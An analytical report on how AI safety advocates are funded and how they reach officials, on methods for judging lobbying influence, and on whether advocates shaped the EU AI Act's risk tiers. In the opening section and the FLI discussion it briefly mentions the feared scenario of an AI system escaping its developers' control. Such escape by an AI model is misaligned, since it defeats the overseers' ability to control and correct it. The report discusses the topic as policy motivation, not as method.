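# The influence of AI safety advocacy on early AI regulation and the creation of AI safety institutes

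## Who funds and conducts AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to make governments act on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates fear, among other things, that an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, disable power grids or financial networks, or escape its developers' control. Until about 2018 they mostly wrote for one another. After that they took their concerns to legislators and civil servants, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Britain was setting up the first AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to regulate) and American politicians were writing their first rules for the most capable systems. Several of those measures resemble what the advocates had asked for. Judging whether the advocates caused the resemblance requires knowing who they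 are, who funds them and how they reach officials.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, gives the fullest scholarly account of the field. It defines the sector as the people and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy", which rightly includes donors. Campos founded SaferAI, a French organisation in the same field, so the paper is partly an insider's account, though a fairly critical one.

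### Catastrophic risk and present harms

A second community, usually called AI ethics, studies harms that AI systems cause now, such as software that ranks job applicants unfairly, cameras that track whole populations, and automation that removes jobs. It grew out of computing and engineering ethics and reached governments early. Campos and Schiff observe that official AI strategies very often include long sections on ethics. Safety advocates therefore entered a policy debate that already included other critics of AI.

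The AI safety and AI ethics communities both worry about manipulation, privacy and lost jobs, and both favour independent audits and more openness from developers. A law that makes a company test its model before release and publish the results meets some of the demands of each. But they disagree about priorities. Many on the ethics side regard talk of extinction as overblown, even pseudoscientific, and as a distraction from harm that people already suffer. Many on the safety side answer that a catastrophe would be far worse.

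AI safety advocates do not always support AI regulation. Alexander Berger heads Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that they are typically sceptical of rules that would do little about worst-case risks, and that they often find proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. An AI ethics group lobbying for such a proposal could therefore fail to win Coefficient Giving's support.

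Personal grievances deepened the split between safety advocates and the ethics community. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google in 2023 and warned of the technology's dangers, some of her colleagues asked why he had not spoken up for her. Campos and Schiff consider the ethics community the more natural ally for safety advocates, and find it paradoxical that the advocates formed close ties with AI companies but largely failed to form any with ethicists.

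### From a small institute to a policy movement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under another name in 2000. At first he wanted to speed up the development of human-level AI, but by 2005 the institute was instead studying how such AI might harm humanity. At about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought ideas from both institutes to many readers. The institutes' members held that giving an AI human values would be an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI capabilities might at some point increase very suddenly.

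Campos and Schiff trace the culture of these groups first to transhumanism, which welcomes a "post-human" future, and then to the rationalists, an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. In the 2010s, effective altruism (EA) became the stronger influence. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and part of it prioritizes risks from advanced AI.

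Large sums began to arrive in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark. Musk also joined other donors in pledging $1 billion to start OpenAI. Leadership of the field then moved towards people close to EA. Campos and Schiff single out the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who thought the technical problem less hopeless than Yudkowsky did and expected AI to improve gradually. Someone who expects a sudden leap will see little use in a regulator, whereas gradual progress leaves time to test each generation of models, learn from the results and adjust the rules.

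Amodei and Christiano each led safety work at OpenAI and left after 2020. Amodei started Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Christiano started a research non-profit that later gave rise to an organisation for auditing companies' models. So the people building the most capable AI and the people warning about it came in large part from one social circle. Campos and Schiff, borrowing from the blogger Scott Alexander, compare this to environmental activists and oil executives being close friends. They think these ties brought the movement access and learning, and may also have made its core organisations reluctant to fund anything the companies would find hostile.

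AI safety advocates turned to government late. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, wrote that he did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower or raise catastrophic risk, since it might drive development to countries with weaker safety standards. Given that doubt, as Berger and Oehlsen recount, Open Philanthropy paid for academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists, and it often backed people who disagreed with one another. The funder's account describes an investment in people and institutions that could act once someone knew what to ask for. It gives little support to the view that the laws of 2023 to 2025 carried out a plan from 2018.

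Within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians wanted advice on AI. Few people could give it, and many of those who could had come up through the AI safety field. Funders increased their grants for policy work. Some advocates also protested publicly and demanded a pause in AI development, but their movement stayed very small and consisted mostly of experts. Campos and Schiff consider this a weakness compared with the climate and animal welfare movements, whose supporters can march, vote and call their representatives. Without a mass following, the movement has to work mainly through expertise and access, which narrows where researchers need to look for its influence.

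### The funders

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in late 2025, according to the Observer. Open Philanthropy recommends almost all of Good Ventures' grants.

Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on course to exceed $1 billion. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These annual sums cover technical research, security and field-building, so they don't measure spending on lobbying, and they may not be counted the same way as the $330 million. The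 largest single safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human interests. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that global health, not AI, has received the largest share of the couple's giving over the years.

Forbes India reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Neither the couple nor the foundation owns any of OpenAI. Forbes estimated the Anthropic stake at $500 million in November 2025. Earlier that year, the couple had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it.

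Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is a smaller donor with a longer history in the field. He helped found and fund both FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). In 2020 he pledged to give away a sum tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether each year for five years. His commitment for 2024 was $42 million, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($2,100). In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reports that he exceeded this with $51 million in grants, but he does not break the total down by cause. He gives part of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29 million of the fund's $34.33 million in grants to AI.

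FLI is both an advocate and a funder. Its wealth came from the largest known gift to an AI safety advocate. During the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, the makers of SHIB, a joke currency, sent a huge unsolicited quantity of it to Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, and he passed a large part to FLI. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million on paper, but the price of such a token can collapse when a large holder sells. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) puts what FLI actually raised at roughly $500 million, far more than Buterin had thought possible. FLI's income in 2023 was only $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000, and it covered the rest of that year's costs mostly from the Buterin gift. Buterin has since distanced himself from some of the policy work his gift helps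 fund and warned against large-scale lobbying for centralised AI safety rules.

These sums are modest compared with climate philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate giving was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. This implies that AI safety and security received between $450 million and $750 million from all donors. Coefficient Giving was asking other donors for money, so it had an incentive to present the field as underfunded.

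The sums are smaller still compared with the industry's spending. Berger and Oehlsen cite more than $200 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2024, and they describe a new and well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts. But spending on data centres does not measure lobbying. A fair comparison would match the companies' lobbying budgets with the part of the grants that pays for contact with officials, and none of the funders' totals separates out that part. American lobbying disclosures, meanwhile, leave out most of the research and public relations that a company also buys. Comparing a safety funder's whole grant total with a company's declared lobbying therefore makes the advocates' lobbying look far better funded than it is.

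Dependence on so few donors is risky, as the field learned in 2022 when the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader and until then a major EA donor, came to light. It can also be a political disadvantage. Coefficient Giving explains that a group trying to influence conservatives does better with recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy with European ones. It adds that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures at all. More donors may come from the AI industry, which will complicate the field's independence. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties a possible further $40 billion a year to two stock-market listings in the industry.

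### Five routes to officials

Money and people reach governments by five main routes:

- Research: advocates pay for studies that supply officials with concepts, figures and draft proposals, such as work on chip controls and the security of AI models at RAND and other think tanks.
- Placing people in government: courses and fellowships prepare specialists who then take public jobs, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with Open Philanthropy support, counts staff of the British institute among its former students.
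- Direct lobbying: professional staff press lawmakers for particular measures, as the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, does in Washington under a former congressional chief of staff.
- Public letters: well-known scientists and executives sign a short text that the press and politicians can quote.
- Technical help to new agencies: grantees build tests and safety methods that a young institute can use at once, among them Cybench, a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

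Most of what outsiders know about these routes comes from the organisations that use them, which have reason to exaggerate. In a staff biography, for example, the CAIS Action Fund credits its director with "a key role" in shaping a federal risk framework for AI and the CHIPS and Science Act. The claim might be true, but a reader would want a document or a witness from the agency before believing it.

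Lobbying also affects what advocates say in public. The CAIS Action Fund's account of its work begins with the need to maintain American leadership in AI, and the first of its four listed priorities is manufacturing AI chips in the United States. Extinction, the subject of its parent organisation's best-known text, is not among the four. A later law that refers only to national security may therefore be partly the result of advocacy by people who worried mainly about loss of control, even though its wording alone would not show this.

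### The two public statements of 2023

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree to it. The signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Gebru and other ethics researchers attacked the letter for its emphasis on extinction, although Gebru had called for slower AI development the year before.

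The second text came in May from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco. It is a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of professors signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it short to make such concerns easier to voice and to show experts how many of their peers shared them, according to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*.

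None of those three chief executives had signed the March letter, probably because it called on their companies to stop work. The May statement made no specific demands, so they risked little by signing it, and their signatures signaled to governments that even the people building the technology took the danger seriously. Campos and Schiff credit the executives' signatures with much of the press coverage.

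The letter's one concrete demand was a pause, but no government imposed one, and the companies went on training larger models. The May statement had more reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Her speech is good evidence that the statement reached the top of a government and supplied language for it, but much weaker evidence that it changed policy. The Commission had proposed the AI Act more than two years earlier, and ChatGPT had been pushing AI up the agendas of Western governments for months before anyone signed the letter or the statement.

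## How to tell whether an advocate changed a policy

Political scientists usually say that a group has influence if its wishes help cause a decision that suits it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) starts from this definition and reviews how researchers have tried to apply it. Von der Leyen's quotation of the extinction statement would meet this definition only if the Commission then did something it would not otherwise have done.

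### Money, access and agreement

Money is a poor guide to which advocates win, though critics of AI safety advocacy often point to the size of its grants. Dür cites an American project on 98 federal issues in which a group's finances only weakly predicted its success. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) suggest this is because lobbyists rarely lobby alone, and policymakers respond to the overall structure of a conflict rather than to any one group's resources. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, similarly argues that success in the EU depends on the information a whole coalition supplies. Her later book, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2013), also counts the coalition's citizen support and economic power. Credit is therefore hard to assign to any one group. For example, safety and ethics groups both want independent audits, so neither can claim full credit for a law that requires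 them.

A meeting with an official proves little about whether an advocate changed a policy. It shows that the official heard the advocate's argument, but she may have invited him because she already agreed with him, and she may also have met his opponents in the same week.

A policy that matches a group's wishes also does not show that its lobbying worked. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little, perhaps because governments look after economically important interests without being asked. An AI safety group could get what it wanted for a different reason, such as a minister alarmed by ChatGPT deciding on her own that someone should test these models.

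### Reputation among participants

Researchers can do better by surveying lobbyists, officials or outside experts about who mattered. The answers can reflect private conversations as well as public campaigns. Dür considers this simpler than the other methods, but it measures what people believe about influence. Experts may repeat the common view that big companies are powerful. Participants may also overestimate the other side's strength. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power.

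Visible groups also tend to get too much credit. In AI policy, this bias would favour an organisation that publishes an open letter over one that privately sends two pages of text to the official drafting a bill.

Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, show that a reputation for influence can be misleading. They surveyed 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy and compared the answers with what each had asked for in official consultations. Groups with bigger political budgets thought themselves more influential, and others agreed. Yet these groups were less successful in getting the policies they had requested, perhaps because groups spend most when they expect to lose.

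### Preference attainment

Preference attainment measures how close a policy outcome is to what a group asked for. *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (Klüver, 2009) estimates groups' positions from their written submissions and compares them with the final policy text to find the winners and losers. The method can cover many groups and issues and can detect the results of lobbying that nobody saw.

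Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strict an AI law is. The first draft scores 20. A safety advocate wants 100, a rival group wants 70, and the law ends at 60.

| | Safety advocate | Rival group |
|---|---|---|
| Position wanted | 100 | 70 |
| Distance from the draft | 80 | 50 |
| Distance from the final law | 40 | 10 |
| Points gained | 40 | 40 |
| Share of the distance closed | 50% | 80% |

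The rival won if we judge by closeness to the final law, and the two tied at 40 points each if we judge by movement. Neither measure shows who moved the law, because the table would be the same under several explanations. The rival might have persuaded the ministers alone, in which case the law would have ended at 60 without the advocate. The advocate's demand for 100 might have made 70 look moderate, in which case the law would have stopped at 35 without that demand. Or a scandal in the newspapers might have moved the ministers, with neither group having any effect.

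Preference attainment tends to overestimate influence because it gives credit to everyone who got what they wanted, including those who were just lucky. It can also underestimate the influence of groups with extreme demands. Dür cites a study of the 1992 UN climate convention that ranked the United States well below the EU and Japan in influence, and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries. He suspects that the ranking reflects how extreme the American position was. An organisation that demanded a pause in AI development would also score low, even if its demand had changed the debate, because almost any actual law would be far from its position.

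The starting point matters too. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that estimates of success change when researchers account for the reversion point, meaning the rules that would apply if no agreement were reached. Suppose that point is 0 in the example and a company wants 35. The company lost 10 points compared with the draft, because the text moved from 15 points away from its goal to 25, but it gained 10 points compared with having no law, which was 35 points away. An AI company that complains about a new law may therefore still prefer it to what came before.

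### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim against the documents, dates and testimony from a single case. A researcher might compare successive drafts of a bill, read the emails sent between drafts and interview the people who wrote them.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for such evidence. A true explanation must pass a hoop test, but a false one might pass it too. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, but failing it does not rule the explanation out. A doubly decisive test confirms an explanation that passes and rules out one that fails, while a straw-in-the-wind test only slightly raises or lowers confidence in it. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. In a 2019 addendum, he recommends newer Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. The researcher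 starts with a probability that the explanation is true and revises it as evidence comes in.

In an invented example, an advocate asked for a clause on reporting accidents with AI systems, and a law now contains one. Before looking at the records, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the advocate was decisive, meaning that the law would not contain the clause without him. In 100 cases like this one, the researcher would expect the advocate to be decisive in 20 and not in the other 80.

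The researcher first learns that the advocate attended a meeting with the drafters. She thinks this was 90% likely if he was decisive and 60% likely if he was not, since drafters meet many people. Of the 100 imagined cases, 18 with a decisive advocate and 48 with a non-decisive one would include such a meeting. The chance that he was decisive is now 18 out of 66, or about 27%, only slightly above the 20% she started with. If he had not met the drafters, it would have fallen to 2 out of 34, or about 6%, so attendance works much like a hoop test.

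Now suppose that instead of the meeting she finds an unusual phrase from the advocate's paper in the law. She puts the chance of this at 60% if he was decisive and 10% if he was not. Out of 100 cases, the phrase would appear in 12 where he was decisive and 8 where he was not, so her estimate rises from 20% to 60%. The phrase is closer to a smoking gun than the meeting, but there is still a 40% chance that he was not decisive.

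The result depends heavily on how distinctive the phrase is. If other groups had used it too, its chance of reaching the law without a decisive advocate might be 40% rather than 10%. Her estimate would then be 12 out of 44, or 27%, the same as for the meeting. Before treating shared wording as evidence, a researcher should check who used it first and who else was using it.

Process tracing typically underestimates influence, because records have gaps and a strict researcher may treat a missing link as proof that nothing happened. This risk is considerable in AI policy, where many advocates, company staff and officials know one another socially and need not write anything down. Interviews can fill gaps, but people misremember and often link separate events into a single story. Dür recommends combining methods, so that process tracing's tendency to underestimate influence offsets preference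 attainment's tendency to overestimate it.

### Would the policy have come anyway?

Every method has to account for what would have happened without the advocate. If the government would have created a testing institute anyway, but a year later or in a weaker form, the advocate still had some influence. An advocate may also have prevented something worse, so a law that looks like a defeat for him may have been a partial success.

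Lobbying may already have shaped the starting point. In the example with the 0-to-100 scale, the draft stood at 20, but advocates might have raised it from 5 before it was published. Dür warns that when interest groups have already got what they wanted in the draft, researchers may see little lobbying and wrongly conclude that the groups had no effect.

Researchers can look for plans that predate the advocate's involvement, or for similar policies in places where advocates were inactive. They also need to consider other causes. Collier's addendum notes that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. For example, ChatGPT could have made ministers want an AI policy while advocates supplied the text, in which case it would be wrong to credit only one.

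Testimony about influence is unreliable partly because many people gain by exaggerating that influence. Advocates have to show donors that their grants achieved something, and AI safety groups depend on very few donors. ControlAI, a campaign group, claims success in the fight over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Critics also have reason to exaggerate, because a law looks less legitimate if a billionaire's grantees appear to have written it. Dür observes that participants may inflate a rival's role to provoke a public backlash.

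Some people have a motive to understate an advocate's influence. An advocate may play down a success to avoid provoking opponents into lobbying, and officials like to say that nobody influenced them. The most useful testimony therefore goes against the speaker's interest, as when an official admits that she copied a clause from an advocate or a campaigner says that his campaign made no difference.

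### What regulators receive in public comments

Written comments to American agencies are among the few channels of influence that outsiders can study in bulk. An agency generally has to invite and consider comments on a proposed rule before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information. Scholars have worried that companies could use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match.

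Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the citations from these, and the researchers checked its accuracy against a sample marked by hand. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

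Businesses cited less evidence than every other type of commenter except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Preprints, which had not yet passed peer review when the comment was submitted, made up 41.9% of all citations to research.

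Many commenters also cited their own organisation's work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis accounted for about 55% of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A small organisation that produces a lot of research can evidently bring much of it to regulators' attention, which is one of the routes to influence that AI safety funders have paid for. However, the study has no separate category for AI safety groups, so it cannot show how many of these citations came from them.

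Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's choices, because these groups cite many kinds of sources. This reading is generous, since a group can cite 20 varied sources in support of one proposal, and the researchers did not record which options each comment favoured.

They also could not test whether the comments had any effect, since many of the requests have not led to a regulation. Even a mention in a final rule would not prove that a comment had changed it. They cite work by Alexander Love, who examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited public comments, they made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. The low citation counts also do not rule out regulatory capture, in which regulation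 comes to serve the industry it should control, because companies can lobby officials privately and testify to Congress.

### Grading the evidence

Nobody has reliable probabilities for the European, British and American cases, and percentages would suggest more precision than the records allow. Three evidence grades are more realistic:

- Direct: documents or participants show that the advocates' input changed the outcome. An example would be an email that supplies new text between two drafts, or an official who explains that she added a clause because of a particular paper.
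- Circumstantial: the advocates had access to the people who made the decision, and the result matches what they had asked for, but only the access and the matching text connect the two.
- None found: the available records do not show even that much.

The copied phrase in the invented example would count as circumstantial evidence, even though it raised the researcher's estimate to 60%. An advocate's claim of success counts as direct evidence only if a document or another participant supports it.

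The grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the size of the influence. There can be direct evidence that an advocate changed a minor definition but only circumstantial evidence that he helped create an institute. A grade should therefore apply to a particular change, such as one to a clause, threshold or date, rather than to a whole law. A grade of "none found" does not rule out influence through an unrecorded private conversation.

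## The EU's risk tiers and the NIST risk framework

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Lawyers call this risk-based regulation. Safety advocates often talk about risk too, and it is fairly easy to check whether they gave the law this form, because the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published one plan before their organisations commented and another afterwards.

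### The four tiers of the 2021 proposal

The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. The risks it covered ran from unacceptable to minimal, according to the summary in the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021). Commission officials presented the scheme at workshops as a pyramid with four levels, which *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) describes in detail:

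- Unacceptable risk: the law bans the practice. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with some exceptions.
- High risk: the developer must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before selling the system. Software that ranks job applicants is an example.
- Low risk: the developer or user has to be open about the AI. A chatbot, for instance, must make clear that it is a machine.
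- Minimal risk: there are no new duties. Most AI belongs here, including spam filters.

The EU drew its risk tiers as a pyramid partly to show companies that most of their products would fall in the wide base, where the law imposed no new requirements.

Much of the high-risk tier came from existing EU product-safety law. A manufacturer of lifts or pacemakers has to show that the product meets legal requirements before selling it, a procedure called conformity assessment. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* applies the same procedure to high-risk AI. If the AI is a safety component of a machine, a medical device or a toy, it is checked as part of the assessment the product already needs. Using technical standards to spell out the requirements and judging a system by its intended purpose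 also come from product-safety law.

Even the idea of risk tiers was familiar in Brussels, so the Commission would not have needed AI safety advocates to suggest it. EU rules sort medical devices into four classes, from low-risk Class I to high-risk Class III, using 22 criteria.

Product-safety law was not a sufficient basis for the EU's risk tiers. In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission noted that this law might not cover software sold on its own, did not in principle cover services, and focused on risks present at the time of sale, although an AI system can change afterwards. The high-risk tier also includes uses such as recruitment because of the EU's concern with discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights.

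### Who proposed tiers first

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. One member was the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019. Two months later it recommended that the EU distinguish several classes of risk and regulate each proportionately.

Tallinn's seat gave a safety advocate real access, since the Commission later drew on the group's guidelines for its list of high-risk requirements. But he was one of 52 members, and the group did not attribute the risk classes to him in its reports. Other members had their own reasons to want the classes, since companies benefit when heavy duties apply to only a few products, and civil-rights groups benefit when outright bans are possible.

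The German government's Data Ethics Commission published a much more specific plan in October 2019. It proposed a "criticality pyramid" with five levels:

1. Systems with little or no potential for harm need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm need measures such as a published risk assessment.
3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm also need approval before use.
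4. Systems with serious potential for harm also need continuous supervision by public authorities.
5. Systems with an untenable potential for harm face a complete or partial ban.

According to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2021 pyramid has one level fewer and closely follows the German reasoning.

The White Paper of February 2020, which came between the two pyramids, had only two categories, high-risk and everything else. An application normally counted as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were to be expected, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and its particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would not qualify, because a fault in it would not pose enough risk. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector. For everything else, the European Commission proposed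 only a voluntary label on top of existing law.

The European Commission had committed itself to a risk-based law before the safety organisations submitted their comments in 2020. It also had political reasons to legislate that did not come from those organisations. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation when she took office in 2019. In October 2020, the EU's heads of government asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation of its own. The Commission also feared that member states would pass conflicting national laws and split the single market.

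What remains open is why two categories became four.

### What the safety organisations asked for

Three groups from the AI safety field answered the Commission's consultation on the White Paper. The Future of Life Institute set out its requests in *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020). The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, submitted *Consultation on the European Commission’s White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, from Cambridge, Valencia and Copenhagen, submitted *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had helped found, published their response.

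FLI made the fullest case for more tiers. It argued that with only two categories, so much depends on the label that companies will first lobby to shrink the high-risk category and then claim that their products fall outside it, and that most AI would escape scrutiny as a result. Belfield and colleagues also suggested more tiers, in a single short paragraph. The Oxford centre supported the two-part test and did not ask for more tiers, though it mentioned in a footnote that a scheme with more tiers might allow developers to assess themselves in some of them.

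FLI and the Cambridge group both presented the German pyramid and the medical-device classes as models. The Commission already knew about the German proposal and, as FLI acknowledged, had referred to it in the White Paper.

The two groups may not have been independent either. Both wanted a company that replaces a professional with AI to take on the professional's legal duties, and both described such a system in almost the same words, as one that performs "a portion of" a human's function or replaces it entirely. One group probably borrowed from the other, or they worked from a shared draft, so their submissions are weaker evidence of broad demand than they appear.

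The table compares the main requests with the proposal of April 2021. "Cambridge" stands for Belfield and colleagues.

| Request | Who made it | Was it in the 2021 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| More than two tiers of risk | FLI, Cambridge | Yes |
| Treat unlikely but catastrophic harms as high-risk | Oxford | Partly: severity and probability both count when the Commission adds uses to the high-risk list |
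| Count harm to society as well as to individuals | All three | Mostly no: the high-risk tier concerns people's health, safety and rights |
| Consider how many people a system affects | Oxford, Cambridge | Partly: only when the Commission adds uses to the list |
| Have outside bodies test high-risk systems before sale | Oxford, Cambridge | Mostly no: developers check most of the listed uses themselves |
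| Apply the requirements to suppliers of multi-purpose AI components | Cambridge | No |
| Reassess systems that keep learning, at intervals set by officials | FLI | Partly: only after a major change that the developer had not planned in advance |
| Cover systems already on the market | Cambridge | Mostly no: only if their design or purpose changes significantly |
| Disclose conflicts of interest between an AI product and its users | FLI, Oxford | No |
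| Collect reports of AI incidents in a database | Oxford, Cambridge | Partly: developers report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Record the computing power used to build a system | Cambridge | Yes, for high-risk systems |

The advocates had the least success with the requests that mattered most to people worried about catastrophe. The Centre for the Governance of AI had objected to the White Paper's wording, under which a sector was high-risk if significant risks could "be expected to occur". This could exclude unlikely but terrible events, such as an accident caused by AI in a nuclear power plant. The centre also warned that a test based on sectors might miss systems with general abilities. Belfield and colleagues wanted duties for the suppliers of multi-purpose components because the component itself might need testing. The Commission left general-purpose AI almost untouched in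 2021, and the EU addressed it only in later negotiations.

The top tier also differs from what FLI had in mind. FLI wanted room for a ban partly because advanced systems might one day escape human control. None of the practices the Commission proposed to ban related to that risk. They included social scoring by public authorities and harmful manipulation, both familiar concerns of civil-rights groups.

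Several of the partial matches also have an obvious common source. For example, FLI asked developers to monitor their systems after sale, and the proposal required this for high-risk AI. But FLI took the idea from German product law and the EU's system for tracking the side effects of medicines, which Commission officials knew at least as well as FLI did.

The request about computing power is the most interesting match because it is so specific. The White Paper had suggested that developers document the methods used to "build, test and validate" a system. Belfield and colleagues repeated this phrase and asked the Commission to add the computational resources used for those steps. The 2021 proposal's annex on technical documentation listed the computational resources used to "develop, train, test and validate" the system. Few others would have thought of this in 2020, but several of the Cambridge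 researchers had recommended it in a report that spring. However, the White Paper also expressed concern about the environmental impact of training AI, and an official might have added the same line for that reason.

On the scale set out earlier, the evidence that safety advocates gave the EU's law its risk-based form rates as "none found", since the expert group, the German commission and product-safety law are enough to explain it. The evidence that advocates influenced the move from two tiers to four only just rates as "circumstantial", because the German pyramid explains the move equally well. The evidence for their influence on the line on computing power is also circumstantial, but it rests on a better match. In *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute lists its open letter and its feedback on the White Paper but claims no credit for the tiers.

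### The other 1,200 responses

The three submissions were a tiny part of the 1,216 contributions to the Commission's consultation, which ran from February to June 2020 (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024, *AI regulation in the European Union*). The study left out 460 contributions that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, businesses and their associations sent 201, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 109, and academic institutions 85, according to the preprint (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023, *AI Regulation in the European Union*). The other 110 came from trade unions, public authorities and others.

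The consultation included questions with answers from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about possible harms, such as discrimination and danger to safety. They did the same for six questions about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. A statistical model then gave these predicted scores for each type of respondent:

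| | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted looser rules, but they still scored above 4 on support for mandatory requirements. The main disagreement was about how strict the law should be. Technology companies seemed less concerned than other businesses by about 0.4 points, though the difference was only weakly significant, and their support for requirements did not differ significantly from that of other firms. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

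These scores make it hard to argue that the Commission needed safety advocates to persuade it that Europe wanted binding rules. FLI and the two British centres were probably not in the main sample, since FLI was based in Massachusetts and Britain had left the EU that January. Tallberg and colleagues found similar results when they added respondents from outside the EU.

The written comments also help explain why the Commission let developers assess most high-risk systems themselves instead of requiring independent testing. An NGO for undocumented migrants wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance, much as the Oxford and Cambridge researchers did, while businesses tended to prefer more self-regulation. The Commission's decision was closer to the business position, so the safety researchers and other civil society groups lost on this point.

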